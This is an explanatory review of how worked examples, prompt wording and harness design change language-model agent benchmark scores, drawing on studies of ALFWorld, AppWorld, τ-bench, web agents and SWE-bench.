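# Worked examples and prompt wording in the evaluation of language model agents

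## How an agent is tested and what its prompt contains

A language model agent is a language model that works on a task in repeated steps. At each step, the model produces an action, a program carries it out, and the result comes back as text for the next step. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with an automatic check at the end of each, and usually report each model's score as the share of tasks it solved. The agent receives a prompt, which is text someone wrote to explain the task. The prompt may include worked examples, also called demonstrations, which are records of solved tasks placed before the task the agent has to do. Both the examples and the wording of the instructions can change the score.

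### One household task from start to finish

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns household chores from a visual robotics benchmark into text games. The player types commands such as "open fridge 1" and gets a line of description back. There are six types of chore, such as cleaning an object and putting it somewhere. The usual test consists of 134 games set in rooms that do not occur in the training games.

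In one ALFWorld game, the agent stands in a kitchen with six cabinets, three countertops, three drawers and a sink, and has to put a clean knife on a countertop. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) includes the full record of a run on this game. The paper's method, also called ReAct, prompts the agent to alternate written thoughts with actions.

The prompt for such a run begins with an instruction: "Interact with a household to solve a task. Here are two examples" (reproduced in Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*). Two worked examples of the same type of chore follow. Yao and colleagues annotated three examples of each type of chore by hand and built six prompts from them, one for each ordered pair. In one of the cleaning examples, the chore is to put a clean lettuce on a dining table. The first thought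 sets out the plan, and the second lists likely places for a lettuce. The fridge holds only a cup, an egg and two potatoes, and the lettuce is on the table. The agent then takes it, washes it in the sink and puts it back. The whole example contains five thoughts and eight actions. The new kitchen and the new chore come after the two examples.

The model's own output starts here, with a thought that breaks the goal into finding a knife, taking it, cleaning it and putting it down. The game returns "OK.", since a thought changes nothing in the kitchen. A second thought lists the places where a knife is likely to be. The first action is "go to cabinet 1", and the first observation is that the cabinet holds a bowl. The agent goes to all six cabinets and all three drawers. Six of the nine are closed, and it opens none of those, although the lettuce example does open the closed fridge. The agent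 finds a knife on the second countertop, takes it, washes it in the sink and puts it on countertop 1. The run has sixteen actions and five thoughts. The lettuce example also has five thoughts, and their phrasing is almost the same, with "lettuce" in place of "knife".

The final check concerns only the state of the simulated kitchen. The game engine stores that state as a set of facts (for example, the mug is in the microwave and the microwave is closed), updates them after each valid command, and prints "You won!" when the goal is met. A run that takes unnecessary steps counts as much as a direct one if it finishes within the step limit.

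Yao and colleagues also ran the same game with a prompt whose examples contained actions but no thoughts. That agent found the knife, gave the cleaning command while still standing at a countertop, received "Nothing happens." and kept repeating the same series of commands. ALFWorld returns this line for every failed command, whether the grammar or the location was wrong, so the agent gets no hint of what to correct. The original instruction doesn't list the commands either, so the model can pick up a phrasing like "clean knife 1 with sinkbasin 1" only from the examples. A prompt for the same game in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) instead lists ten permitted commands in the instructions.

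### The loop as a formula

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, write one turn of the loop as a draw from a probability distribution, P(thought, action | context, history). With the context split into its two parts, this becomes:

*r*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ₊₁ ~ P( · | *p*, *q*, *h*ₜ )

Here *r* is a thought and *a* an action. The general part of the context, *p*, holds the instructions and any worked examples, and the task part, *q*, describes the task at hand. The history *h*ₜ is everything that has happened so far, (*r*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *r*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ), where *o* stands for an observation. The environment executes the new action, the resulting observation joins the history, and the model generates again, until the run reaches an end state. The complete history of a run is its trajectory. (The formula pairs every action with a thought. In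 ReAct's version of ALFWorld thoughts are sparser, and the model itself generates them at some points and not at others.)

Only the history has a time index, because the general part *p* is the same at every step. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the surrounding program has to send all of *p* again each time. If each thought and each action in the knife game takes one call, the model processes both worked examples 21 times. Verma and colleagues put their use at about 14 million tokens (word pieces) of input and 150,000 of output for 134 games, or about 104,000 in and 1,100 out per game. They attribute this to the repeated prompting after each action.

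A worked example is therefore part of the input for every choice in the run, including those long after the opening plan. If it shows an agent that checks one place after another and states the next subgoal after each success, that pattern is still in the input when the model chooses its last action. But as the history grows, the example makes up a smaller share of the text and is further from the end.

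### From worked examples to tool descriptions

The program that sends the prompt is part of the harness, or scaffold, which is everything around the model in a test. In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) count prompts, memory, tool interfaces and parsers among its parts. A parser is the code that turns the model's output into an executable command. The harness also includes the control loop and the limits on a run.

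Worked examples entered prompts before language models commonly acted as agents. Around 2020, adapting a model to a new task usually meant fine-tuning, that is, further training on thousands of labelled cases, which changes the model's weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested an alternative on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. They put solved cases into the prompt, added an unsolved one, and let the model continue the text with its weights unchanged. They called this in-context learning and fixed the vocabulary still in use:

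- **Few-shot**: the prompt contains several worked examples. For GPT-3 this typically meant 10 to 100, as many as its input window of 2,048 tokens could hold.
- **One-shot**: the prompt contains an instruction and a single example.
- **Zero-shot**: the prompt contains an instruction and no example.

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. Brown and colleagues considered the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because an instruction alone can leave the desired format unclear. For example, a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash does not specify what the table should contain. The terms refer only to the number of examples in the prompt, so a model tested zero-shot may still have seen many similar tasks in training.

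ReAct applied the method to agents. Each example was a whole trajectory that a person had written out, with thoughts, actions and observations. Two examples were enough for each ALFWorld prompt, and one was enough for WebShop, a simulated online shop. With the best of the six ALFWorld prompts, ReAct solved 71% of the games, while the best agent that Shridhar and colleagues had trained by imitation, on about 100,000 expert trajectories per task type, solved 37%. In 2025 Gupta and colleagues described ReAct as the predominant way to build agents, but Verma and colleagues found that its success depends heavily on examples that resemble the task.

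Many current agents nevertheless run on instructions and tool descriptions alone. One reason is that newer models, as Zhu and colleagues observe, increasingly acquire agentic behaviour in post-training, the stage that follows the initial learning from large amounts of text, so a prompt no longer has to demonstrate the loop. Native function calling also removes the need to demonstrate the syntax, because the developer passes each tool's name, parameters and purpose as structured data and the model returns a structured call. Examples can also be hard to supply. Yao and colleagues noted in 2022 that complex tasks with many possible actions need more examples than may fit into the input. According to Gupta and colleagues, most agent benchmarks supply a final answer or a checker but no solutions that could serve as examples.

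τ-bench follows the newer pattern. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, set an agent to serve the customers of a shop or an airline: a second language model plays the customer, and the agent has tools for reading and changing a database and a written policy that it must follow. A run succeeds if the final database matches the single correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the information that the customer needed. In the main version of the agent the system prompt, the standing text at the head of every call, is simply the policy, and the tools arrive through function calling. Even the text-based ReAct variant in that study works zero-shot, from an instruction to write a thought and then an action. Long prompts do not disappear with the examples, however. For GPT-4o on the retail tasks, input accounted for 95.9% of the agent's cost, mainly because of the policy and the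 tool definitions.

Gupta and colleagues studied examples on a third benchmark, AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Venmo and Spotify. The agent operates the apps by writing Python code, which can use 457 APIs (functions that let a program control an app). *ProST* (2025) reports 750 tasks from 250 scenarios. Unit tests check that the agent made the required changes and no others, and a task counts as solved only if all its tests pass.

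No standard prompt exists for testing agents. Zhu and colleagues compare the prompt of BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, with that of smolagents, a general library for building agents. The BFCL prompt has about 200 words and fixes an output format. The smolagents prompt has about 2,000 words and includes worked examples and a planning procedure. Results from either prompt can be reported as a model's "tool-use score".

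### What the score is a score of

The usual score is the success rate, or pass@1, which is the share of tasks the agent solves when it attempts each task once. Because the model's output varies randomly between runs, as does the simulated customer's in τ-bench, testers often run each task several times and average the results. A task with *k* successes in *n* runs then contributes *k*/*n*. The average can hide a lot of inconsistency. GPT-4o had a success rate of about 61% on τ-bench's retail tasks, but its chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts was only about 25%.

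*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark score as a function S(*m*, *c*, *j*) of the model *m*, the harness *c* and the scorer *j*, which is the rule that turns a finished run into a number. For the knife game, *c* includes the two worked examples, the text commands and the step limit, and *j* is the engine's test of whether the goal has been met. In τ-bench, *c* includes the policy, and *j* compares databases and searches the agent's messages.

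A leaderboard reports this function at one fixed harness *c*₀ and one fixed scorer *j*₀, listing S(*m*₁, *c*₀, *j*₀), S(*m*₂, *c*₀, *j*₀) and so on. Each score depends on the harness and scorer as well as the model, so the list does not by itself establish facts about *m*₁ and *m*₂, although readers treat it as if it did. In the extreme case, the harness accounts for nearly all of the score. In a data-extraction benchmark that Zhang and colleagues audited, two leading models both scored 97.5 and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

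Prompt sensitivity is how much a score changes when the prompt changes but the task does not. In symbols, it is the difference between S(*m*, *c*, *j*) and S(*m*, *c*′, *j*), where *c* and *c*′ are harnesses that differ only in their prompts. The change may be a paraphrase, which rewords an instruction but keeps its meaning, or it may add, remove or replace a worked example.

If a new prompt adds five points to every model's score, the ranking stays the same and only the level is in doubt. Comparison is harder when there is an interaction, in which the same change helps one model more than another, or harms one of them. An experiment on τ-bench's airline tasks gives an idea of how large this effect can be. With the policy in the prompt, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks and GPT-3.5 solved 10.8%. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy, GPT-4o solved 10.8% and GPT-3.5 solved 9.6%, so the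 gap shrank from 22.4 points to 1.2. The task requires the information in the policy, so removing it goes beyond prompt sensitivity as just defined, but only the prompt changed.

One response is to hold the harness constant. Zhu and colleagues argue for a shared harness in all comparisons between models, and *Beyond Task Success* (2026) introduces a benchmark that runs every model in the same harness, so that differences in the process can be treated as differences between models. This is fairer, since no model gets a better prompt than another. But it still yields only S(*m*₁, *c*₀, *j*₀) and S(*m*₂, *c*₀, *j*₀) for a single *c*₀, and somebody chose its wording from many possible ones and decided whether to include worked examples. This leaves open what a score shows about a model when the prompt could have been different.

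## How worked examples raise an agent's score

A worked example gives an agent several kinds of information, so a higher score alone does not show which kind the agent had been missing. The lettuce example from the ALFWorld prompt contains at least four kinds.

### Four things an example can supply

| What the example supplies | In the lettuce example | A comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
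| The syntax of valid actions | The wording of the cleaning command | The example against a list of all commands and their grammar |
| Facts about the environment | Cleaning works only at the sink | The example against a plain list of the facts it contains |
| A procedure to copy | Find, take, clean, put down | An example of the same type of chore against an example of another type |
| A model of how to explore and when to stop | Try likely places in turn and finish once the goal is met | The full trajectory against the same trajectory with the searching cut out |

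In practice, these comparisons don't fully separate the effects. A list of commands that includes "clean knife 1 with sinkbasin 1" shows the syntax but also reveals that knives are cleaned at the sink, and an example of the wrong chore still shows how to search. The simplest experiment, which compares prompts with and without an example, changes all four things at once. Knowing the syntax can also be insufficient. In the ReAct run whose examples had actions but no thoughts, the agent worded the cleaning command correctly but gave it at a countertop.

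A worked example can raise a score by bringing out an ability that the bare prompt did not, or by supplying knowledge that the model lacked. Evaluators use the term elicitation for efforts to bring out existing ability. One way to tell the two apart is to try to get the same result without the example, using a clearer instruction, a different interface or more attempts. If the model succeeds, the zero-shot score understated its ability. If the model can solve the task only with the content of the example, the higher score is partly a measure of the example. Some cases fall in between, because agents can often look up what they do not know. The example then saves them the search, which matters when the number of steps or the budget is limited.

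### Solved tasks as examples on AppWorld

Gupta and colleagues varied the examples in more ways than most researchers do. They tested a ReAct agent on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, mainly with GPT-4o and also with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. AppWorld's normal test set has 168 tasks that resemble the training tasks, while its challenge set has 417 tasks that are more complex and involve apps that do not occur in training.

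The agent produced its own examples. Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4o attempt each of the 147 tasks in the training and development sets, with the most similar task solved so far as an example in the prompt. AppWorld's unit tests checked each attempt. Trajectories that passed were added to the pool of examples for the remaining tasks, and GPT-4o retried the failed tasks in the next round. It solved 141 of the 147 tasks this way.

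The agent then attempted the normal test set zero-shot and under several conditions with examples. In the fixed condition, it saw the same trajectory, handwritten by AppWorld's developers, before every task. In the other conditions, the examples came from the pool, chosen either at random or by how similar their task descriptions were to the new one. One similarity measure compares the two descriptions as wholes. Another, BERTScore recall, estimates word by word how much of the new description the old one covers. Two examples can also be chosen jointly, so that together they cover as much of the new task as possible.

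| Examples in the prompt | Tasks solved (%) | Tasks solved in repeated runs (%) | Scenarios solved (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 22.0 | 15.2 | 21.9 |
| One, fixed and handwritten | 50.6 | 40.5 | 30.4 | 14.6 |
| One, random | 58.9 | 43.5 | 37.5 | 14.8 |
| One, most similar | 64.0 | 57.1 | 44.6 | 13.4 |
| Two, random | 58.9 | 45.8 | 33.9 | 13.8 |
| Two, selected jointly | 65.8 | 61.3 | 53.6 | 11.5 |

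A scenario in AppWorld consists of three variants of one task, and it counts as solved only if the agent solves all three. Gupta and colleagues use scenario scores to measure robustness and scores on repeated runs to measure reliability.

One example from the most similar task raised success by 29 points over zero-shot and by 13.4 points over the fixed example (the paper's introduction gives 16, which does not match its results). A random trajectory from the pool raised success by 23.8 points over zero-shot, so most of the gain does not depend on similarity. A random trajectory will seldom contain the procedure that the new task needs, but it does show working Python calls, and it would normally show how an agent finds the right function in AppWorld's documentation app before using it. The gain therefore seems to come more from seeing syntax, general facts about the environment and a way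 of exploring than from having a procedure to copy.

Using the most similar example instead of a random one raised the share of tasks solved by 5.1 points, but it raised the share solved in repeated runs by 13.6. An agent with a random example could often solve a task once and then fail it on another attempt. Gupta and colleagues report the largest gains over the fixed example, 20.8 points in reliability and 23.2 in robustness, for two jointly selected examples. Those gains combine the effect of better examples with the effect of having two. A single similar example raised reliability by 16.6 points and robustness by 14.2.

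The reason a random trajectory beat the handwritten one by 8.3 points is less clear. Gupta and colleagues describe the handwritten trajectory as simplified, whereas those in the pool are records of real runs. Real runs may be better examples of how to explore, since they include the lookups that a simplified solution leaves out. But the random condition also used different trajectories for different tasks, whereas any weakness in the handwritten one affected all 168. To separate the two explanations, one would have to rerun the test with a single trajectory from the pool for every task, or with shortened versions of the pool's trajectories.

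On the challenge set, two jointly selected examples raised success from 33.6% with the fixed example to 38.7%, a gain of 5.1 points, compared with 15.2 on the normal set. No trajectory in the pool uses the challenge set's new apps, so no example could contain details of their functions. The smaller gain is some evidence that such details make up a good part of what a similar example supplies, although the tasks in this set are also harder in other ways.

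For GPT-4o, these examples partly revealed ability the model already had and partly supplied knowledge. GPT-4o had written the trajectories itself, so they required nothing beyond its ability. But unit tests had filtered out the failures, and the trajectories preserved details that a zero-shot agent has to find again on every task. The drop from 21.9 steps to 11.5 fits this reading. GPT-4o-mini's examples also came from GPT-4o, so its score in that experiment included work that the larger model had done. With two selected trajectories and some shorter excerpts, GPT-4o-mini's success rate was 14.3 percentage points higher than with the fixed example, and it took 40% fewer steps.

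The choice of examples also changed how GPT-4o ranked against other systems. Gupta and colleagues compared it with 11 agents that another team had built by training Qwen-2.5, a 32-billion-parameter model, on such tasks. With the fixed example, GPT-4o solved more of the normal set than two of the 11. With two selected examples, it beat all but the best, which solved 71.3%. The trained agents' scores were the same in both comparisons.

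### What the examples cost

Each additional trajectory added on the order of 100,000 tokens per task, because the harness resends the whole prompt at every step. A second trajectory raised the average cost of a task by 40%.

Gupta and colleagues therefore also tried snippets. After each step, the harness searches the pool for up to two thoughts similar to the one the agent has just written. For each match, it copies the accompanying action and observation, along with the following step, to the very end of the prompt. This excerpt stays there for only one step. Gupta and colleagues expected snippets to help because they put a relevant example close to the point where the model has to choose, and models give more weight to recent text.

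Snippets cost very little and generally improved performance, but by less than whole trajectories did. Gupta and colleagues recommend using as many trajectories as possible and adding a few snippets, but their own best configuration gives little support for adding the snippets. When snippets were added to a prompt with two jointly selected trajectories, success stayed at 65.8% on the normal set and fell from 38.7% to 38.2% on the challenge set.

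A third design splits a task into subtasks (6.2 on average) and gives the agent trajectories from similar subtasks as examples. These are much shorter than whole-task trajectories, so more of them fit into the prompt. This agent still did worse than ReAct, probably because it has to plan before seeing any of the environment.

### Examples with the wrong instruction

In AppWorld's random condition, both the instruction and the actions in the example belong to another task. In *BAGEL*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2024) instead kept relevant actions and broke only their link to the instruction. They used PaLM 2, a Google model of the time.

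BAGEL produces examples without human help. The model first acts in an environment without a task. Given a second prompt, it writes an instruction that fits what it did, then tries to carry out that instruction. These two steps alternate up to five times, stopping early if the model, given another prompt, judges that the instruction and the actions match. At test time, the agent receives the examples whose instructions are most similar to its own task. On ten difficult tasks from MiniWoB++, a collection of small simulated web pages, the average score rose from 46.8 to 61.0. On ToolQA, where the agent answers questions by chaining tools such as databases and calculators, it rose from 40.9 to 42.2.

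In the shuffled condition, Murty and colleagues gave the agent the same examples it would otherwise have received on ToolQA, but swapped the instructions among them so that no trajectory matched its instruction. The agent scored 41.4, which is 0.5 points above zero-shot and 0.8 below its score with correctly matched examples. Murty and colleagues conclude that part of the benefit comes simply from seeing valid actions, and they cite earlier work on text classification in which examples helped largely by showing what inputs and labels look like.

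The conclusion is plausible, but half a point is weak evidence for it, particularly as the model's output was sampled with a good deal of randomness. When Murty and colleagues chose the examples at random from the whole collection, the score fell to 38.0, below that of the agent with no examples. Random examples also contain valid actions, so they should have helped if valid syntax were enough. The shuffled examples, by contrast, take their actions from tasks similar to the one at hand, so they show tools that the agent is likely to need. They probably helped through a mixture of syntax and facts about the relevant tools.

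Counts of rejected actions are more direct evidence. When an action failed, such as typing into a checkbox or calling a tool with the wrong syntax, the harness returned the error and prompted the agent for another action. With BAGEL's examples, the average number of such failures fell from 1.3 to 0.1 on a MiniWoB++ task that involves choosing a date, from 3.0 to 0.6 on a flight-booking task, and from 3.0 to 1.9 on ToolQA. Some of these errors come from missing facts more than from bad syntax, since a model cannot predict whether a given date field accepts typed text or requires clicks through a calendar.

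Whether an example's instruction matches its actions does matter on MiniWoB++. When Murty and colleagues removed the examples whose actions did not achieve their stated instruction, the average score rose by another 7 points. The agent evidently uses the link between instruction and actions, and mismatched examples lower its score.

BAGEL's examples contain the results of the model's own exploration, with no human expertise and nothing from a stronger model. The zero-shot agent had no chance to explore before its first task, so the gain on the date task seems to come from knowledge the examples supplied.

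### One demonstration from the same website

If facts about an environment matter, an example from the same website should help more than one from a related website. *AdaptAgent* (Verma, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) tested web agents with both kinds of example. The agent used GPT-4o, read screenshots and the page's code, and received one recorded human demonstration.

On Mind2Web, a benchmark of recorded tasks on real websites, a demonstration from the same website raised success from 15.8% to 22.5%. In a separate set of tasks, a demonstration from only the same broad domain raised success from 19.5% to 24.0%. The same-website demonstration gave the larger gain, as expected, but the comparison is loose because the two sets contain different tasks.

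Mind2Web's scoring may inflate such gains, because a task counts as solved only if every step matches the one a person took when recording the task. A human demonstration may therefore help the agent choose the route the recorders preferred, even when another would have worked equally well. VisualWebArena avoids much of this problem by checking the outcome on working copies of a forum, a classifieds site and a shop. One demonstration raised success there from 17.6% to 21.4%, and from 18.0% to 23.2% for a version of the agent that saw screenshots with numbered marks.

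The same team also removed the screenshots from the demonstration, leaving only the text. Success on VisualWebArena was then 19.1% for the plain agent and 20.9% for the one with marked screenshots, roughly halfway between their scores with no demonstration and with the full one. A text-only demonstration still contains the actions and their order, so about half of the gain seems to depend on what the screenshots add, namely what the pages look like and where things are. In a small test on 30 Mind2Web tasks, going from one demonstration to ten brought only slight improvements.

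### When the agent cannot work without examples

The effects are much larger when the harness has its own notation. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) introduces an agent, DOLORES, that solves a problem by writing short pieces of Python. The code can calculate directly, ask a language model a small question, or start a new copy of the agent on a subtask. In one worked example, the task is to find which volleyball court in the "City by the Bay" has hosted the most matches that went to a tie-break. The solution uses a single model call to resolve the nickname and a copy of the agent to list the courts. Further copies find each court's scores and count the tie-breaks, and a line of Python picks the maximum.

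The prompt contains five to ten such examples for each benchmark. The developers made up two or three representative tasks, talked through how they would solve them, and translated their reasoning into the notation. For the ablation (a test that removes one component to measure its contribution), they ran Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, with three versions of the prompt, one with the examples, one without them, and one with three written principles in their place. The principles are to leave to code whatever code can do, divide a task until each part is manageable, and keep each division small.

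| Benchmark | With examples | Without examples | With principles instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthWorlds | 0.345 | 0.041 | 0.036 |
| PhantomWiki | 0.373 | 0.113 | 0.080 |
| DeepSearchQA | 0.241 | 0.139 | 0.117 |
| Oolong-real | 0.137 | 0.036 | 0.033 |

The scores are F1 values, which run from 0 to 1 and give partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. SynthWorlds questions require several facts from different documents, and all names are replaced with invented ones so that the model cannot answer from memory. The agent gave exactly correct answers to 0.6% of these questions without examples and 32.5% with examples.

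The paper's interpretation is that current models divide up a problem by analogy with concrete cases and cannot apply stated rules. The ablation shows that these three rules were no substitute for the examples, but it doesn't show that they failed because they lacked a procedure. The examples also demonstrate the notation, including how to call the model, start a copy of the agent, pass it a variable, and submit an answer, and the rules do not. A fairer test of the interpretation would add a complete manual for the notation to the rules, or use examples in the same notation from unrelated tasks.

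Other results in the same paper suggest that much of the collapse came from the harness. Qwen3-32B scored 0.228 on SynthWorlds with an ordinary ReAct harness and 0.281 with CodeAct, a similar design in which the actions are Python code. Both harnesses had their own worked examples. Because the model could reach 0.281 with CodeAct, its score of 0.041 in another harness does not mean it had lost the ability to answer such questions. Most of the difference therefore arose because the examples made an unfamiliar tool usable, which let the model use an ability it already had. The further rise from 0.281 to 0.345 is more likely to reflect what the procedure itself contributed, though the two harnesses differ in more than their examples.

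An engineering study comes closer to separating a workflow from specific knowledge. In *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.3 70B calculate the forces at the supports of loaded beams by writing code for OpenSeesPy, a structural engineering library. The agent writes one program, which the harness runs, so it has no long loop in which to recover from errors. Its prompt contains one complete solved problem and, separately, explanations of the main functions with three short usage examples. Liu and colleagues tested the agent on three new beam problems, 500 times each.

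With the full prompt, the agent solved each problem in at least 99.6% of runs. Without the complete example, it never solved any of them, because parts of the program were missing or in the wrong order. Without the function examples, it solved the three problems in 2.6%, 29.6% and 62.3% of runs. Most of these errors came from misplaced points on the beam and wrongly applied loads.

All three function examples show a point load that lies within the span of a distributed load. The first two test problems also have this feature, and their scores fell most when the examples were removed. In the third, the two loads do not overlap, and the agent still solved it more often than not. This pattern suggests that the function examples showed the agent how to handle overlapping loads. The scores of zero without the complete example have a different explanation, because the model did know some mechanics.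 When Liu and colleagues had the same model answer simpler beam problems in plain text, with no code and no example, it was right in 87.1% of runs with a single point load on a beam supported at each end.

### A demonstration for software repair

An example adds less when the interface gives the agent clearer instructions and feedback. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, measured this on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problem reports from 12 Python projects. The agent has to change a project's code so that a set of tests passes. They built an interface with a small number of commands for searching, viewing and editing files. The prompt describes each command, then gives one demonstration, the full trajectory of a successful repair. The harness rejects any edit that would introduce a syntax error and returns a message explaining the error.

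They removed the demonstration in two harnesses, using GPT-4 Turbo and a subset of 300 tasks. With their own interface, success fell from 18.0% to 16.3%, or from 54 tasks to 49. With a plain Linux shell, it fell from 11.0% to 7.3%, or from 33 tasks to 22. So the demonstration accounted for a third of the successes in the shell and less than a tenth in their own interface. Removing the special editing command from that interface lowered success by 7.7 percentage points.

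This fits one of Yang and colleagues' design principles, that simple commands with short descriptions reduce the need for demonstrations. Command syntax was probably not the demonstration's main benefit, because removing the demonstration lowered the score more in the shell, even though GPT-4 Turbo had surely seen a great many shell commands in training and far fewer, if any, of SWE-agent's own. The demonstration may have helped more in the shell because editing several lines of a file there is awkward, and a worked example shows a procedure that succeeds. The model could probably follow that procedure even if it would not have come up with it unprompted.

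However, five tasks out of 300 is a small difference. Yang and colleagues ran their agent six times on this subset and found that the average score was fairly stable but that individual tasks often changed between solved and unsolved. The 11-task difference in the shell is less likely to be due to chance, though it too has no error estimate. In the shell, a solved task cost an average of $1.46 with the demonstration and $0.79 without it.

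Replications with newer models are hard to find. *SWE-Exp* (2025) includes a related ablation with DeepSeek-V3, using an agent that retrieves lessons from earlier repairs. Removing the lessons about how to understand a problem report lowered the agent's success rate from 42.0% to 38.8%. However, these lessons are advice about diagnosis, and the agent kept its other stored experience, so the result does not show how much a full demonstration would help that model.

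SWE-bench has a separate leaderboard, Bash Only, on which every model works in a simple ReAct loop with "just a bash shell and a problem". The leaderboard's description doesn't mention a demonstration. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo solved a third fewer problems in a shell harness when the demonstration was removed. Newer models have had far more training as agents and may lose nothing, but establishing that would require repeating the ablation on each of them.

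## How much depends on which example is shown

In ReAct's ALFWorld prompts, both worked examples show the same type of chore as the task. In April and May 2024, Verma and colleagues changed these examples in twelve ways, kept the tasks and the game the same, and measured the agent's success each time.

### Changing the examples on ALFWorld

The experiment tested four models. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Instruct played all 134 test games. GPT-4 and Claude Opus cost more to run, so they played only 60 games, ten for each type of chore. Verma and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all randomness from the models' choice of words.

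Several changes to the example kept the type of chore the same. One replaced every thought with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." Another moved all the thoughts to the start of the example. The synonym version renamed 36 objects and places, so the fridge became a refrigerator and the cabinet a cupboard, while the game kept the old names. Another version used goal locations that appear in none of the test tasks and added a pointless second round of searching. The shortest-path version removed the searching. In the original apple example, the agent looks in seven places before it finds the apple in the garbage can, but in this version it goes straight there.

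The other changes were to the type of chore shown in the examples. The prompt contained either one example of another type and one of the right type, two of another type, or six covering all types with the right type last.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, both from the right type | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| Uninformative thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
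| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| Other goal location, repeated searching | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Shortest path | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 43.3 |
| Six examples, one of each type | 32 | too long | 23.3 | 50 |
| One from another type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both from another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

The numbers are percentages of games solved. With both examples from another type, no model solved more than 7%. That drop is far too large to be chance, but many of the other differences could be. Success rates like these have a standard error of about 6 percentage points with 60 games and about 4 with 134. Claude Opus's fall from 56.6% to 50% with synonyms means it solved four fewer games.

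Verma and colleagues describe the agents as severely brittle even to minor changes such as synonyms and new goal locations. The table clearly supports this only for GPT-3.5-Turbo with synonyms. GPT-3.5-Instruct did slightly better with synonyms than without. The new goal locations and repeated searching changed the scores of three models by less than 3 points, and Claude Opus's 10-point drop is only slightly larger than the standard error of the difference.

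The synonym test also has a flaw. In the printed prompt, the agent opens the fridge with the command "oballpointpen refrigerator 1". Someone evidently replaced "pen" with "ballpointpen" even inside the word "open", just as "potato" became "saucepanato". The example therefore showed an invalid command, and an agent that copied it could not open anything. This may explain GPT-3.5-Turbo's sharp drop in performance better than the synonyms do.

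The same change often helped one model and harmed another. Shortest-path examples more than doubled GPT-4's success rate and lowered those of the other three models. Uninformative thoughts nearly halved Claude Opus's success rate but raised GPT-4's. The models' starting prompts also differed slightly. The Claude models solved nothing with the original prompt, so Verma and colleagues gave them an extra instruction to output only a single action. With that instruction, GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate fell to 1%, averaged over six runs. Part of the problem may have been that the instruction gives "pick up apple" as a correct action, whereas the command in the examples is "take apple 3 from garbagecan 1".

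### Retrieval, or a missing command?

Verma and colleagues conclude that the agents succeed by approximate retrieval, meaning they copy the nearest solution in the prompt, rather than by reasoning. Their main evidence is that performance collapses when both examples come from another type of chore. All six types take place in the same kind of house and share up to 80% of their actions, so an agent that reasons should be able to adapt.

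The remaining actions matter a great deal, however, because the agent can learn the game's commands only from the examples. Verma and colleagues paired the types arbitrarily, and in five of the six pairs the examples seem to lack a command that the task requires:

| Task | Type of the examples | Missing command |
|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | Examine under a lamp | Put |
| Clean and put | Cool and put | Clean |
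| Heat and put | Put | Heat |
| Cool and put | Put two objects | Cool |
| Examine under a lamp | Clean and put | Switch on the lamp |
| Put two objects | Heat and put | None |

An agent could guess the wording of some commands. For example, "clean knife 1 with sinkbasin 1" has the same form as the command for cooling. But the only response to a wrong guess is "Nothing happens," and even a perfect reasoner couldn't deduce the game's grammar from that. We should therefore expect the collapse whether the agent merely copies or reasons without knowing the commands.

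A run in the later version of the paper, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, shows the difficulty. The agent has to put a pencil on a shelf, but its examples are about examining objects under a lamp. It finds the pencil, states that it must now put it on a shelf, visits the shelves, and concludes that there is nowhere to put it. The run doesn't settle whether the agent failed because it lacked the command for putting an object down. The agent appeared to know what to do, but it also failed this task at the shelves with the original examples, which contain that command.

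Two smaller tests by Verma and colleagues are better evidence for copying, because the examples contained every command the task needed. GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when it had to put two objects somewhere but the examples showed the agent placing only one. It fell from 18% to 0% when the model had to put an object somewhere but the agent in the examples also heated the object. Both tests used only this model, and they covered two types of chore, which make up fewer than a third of the 134 games.

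The main tables in both versions of the paper show that a wrong example is worse than a right one, but they have no zero-shot condition, so they don't show whether it is worse than none. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude Opus did as well with one right and one wrong example as with two right ones, which hints that these models needed at least one right example and that the wrong one did no visible harm. GPT-3.5-Instruct lost more than half its successes when one of the two examples was wrong.

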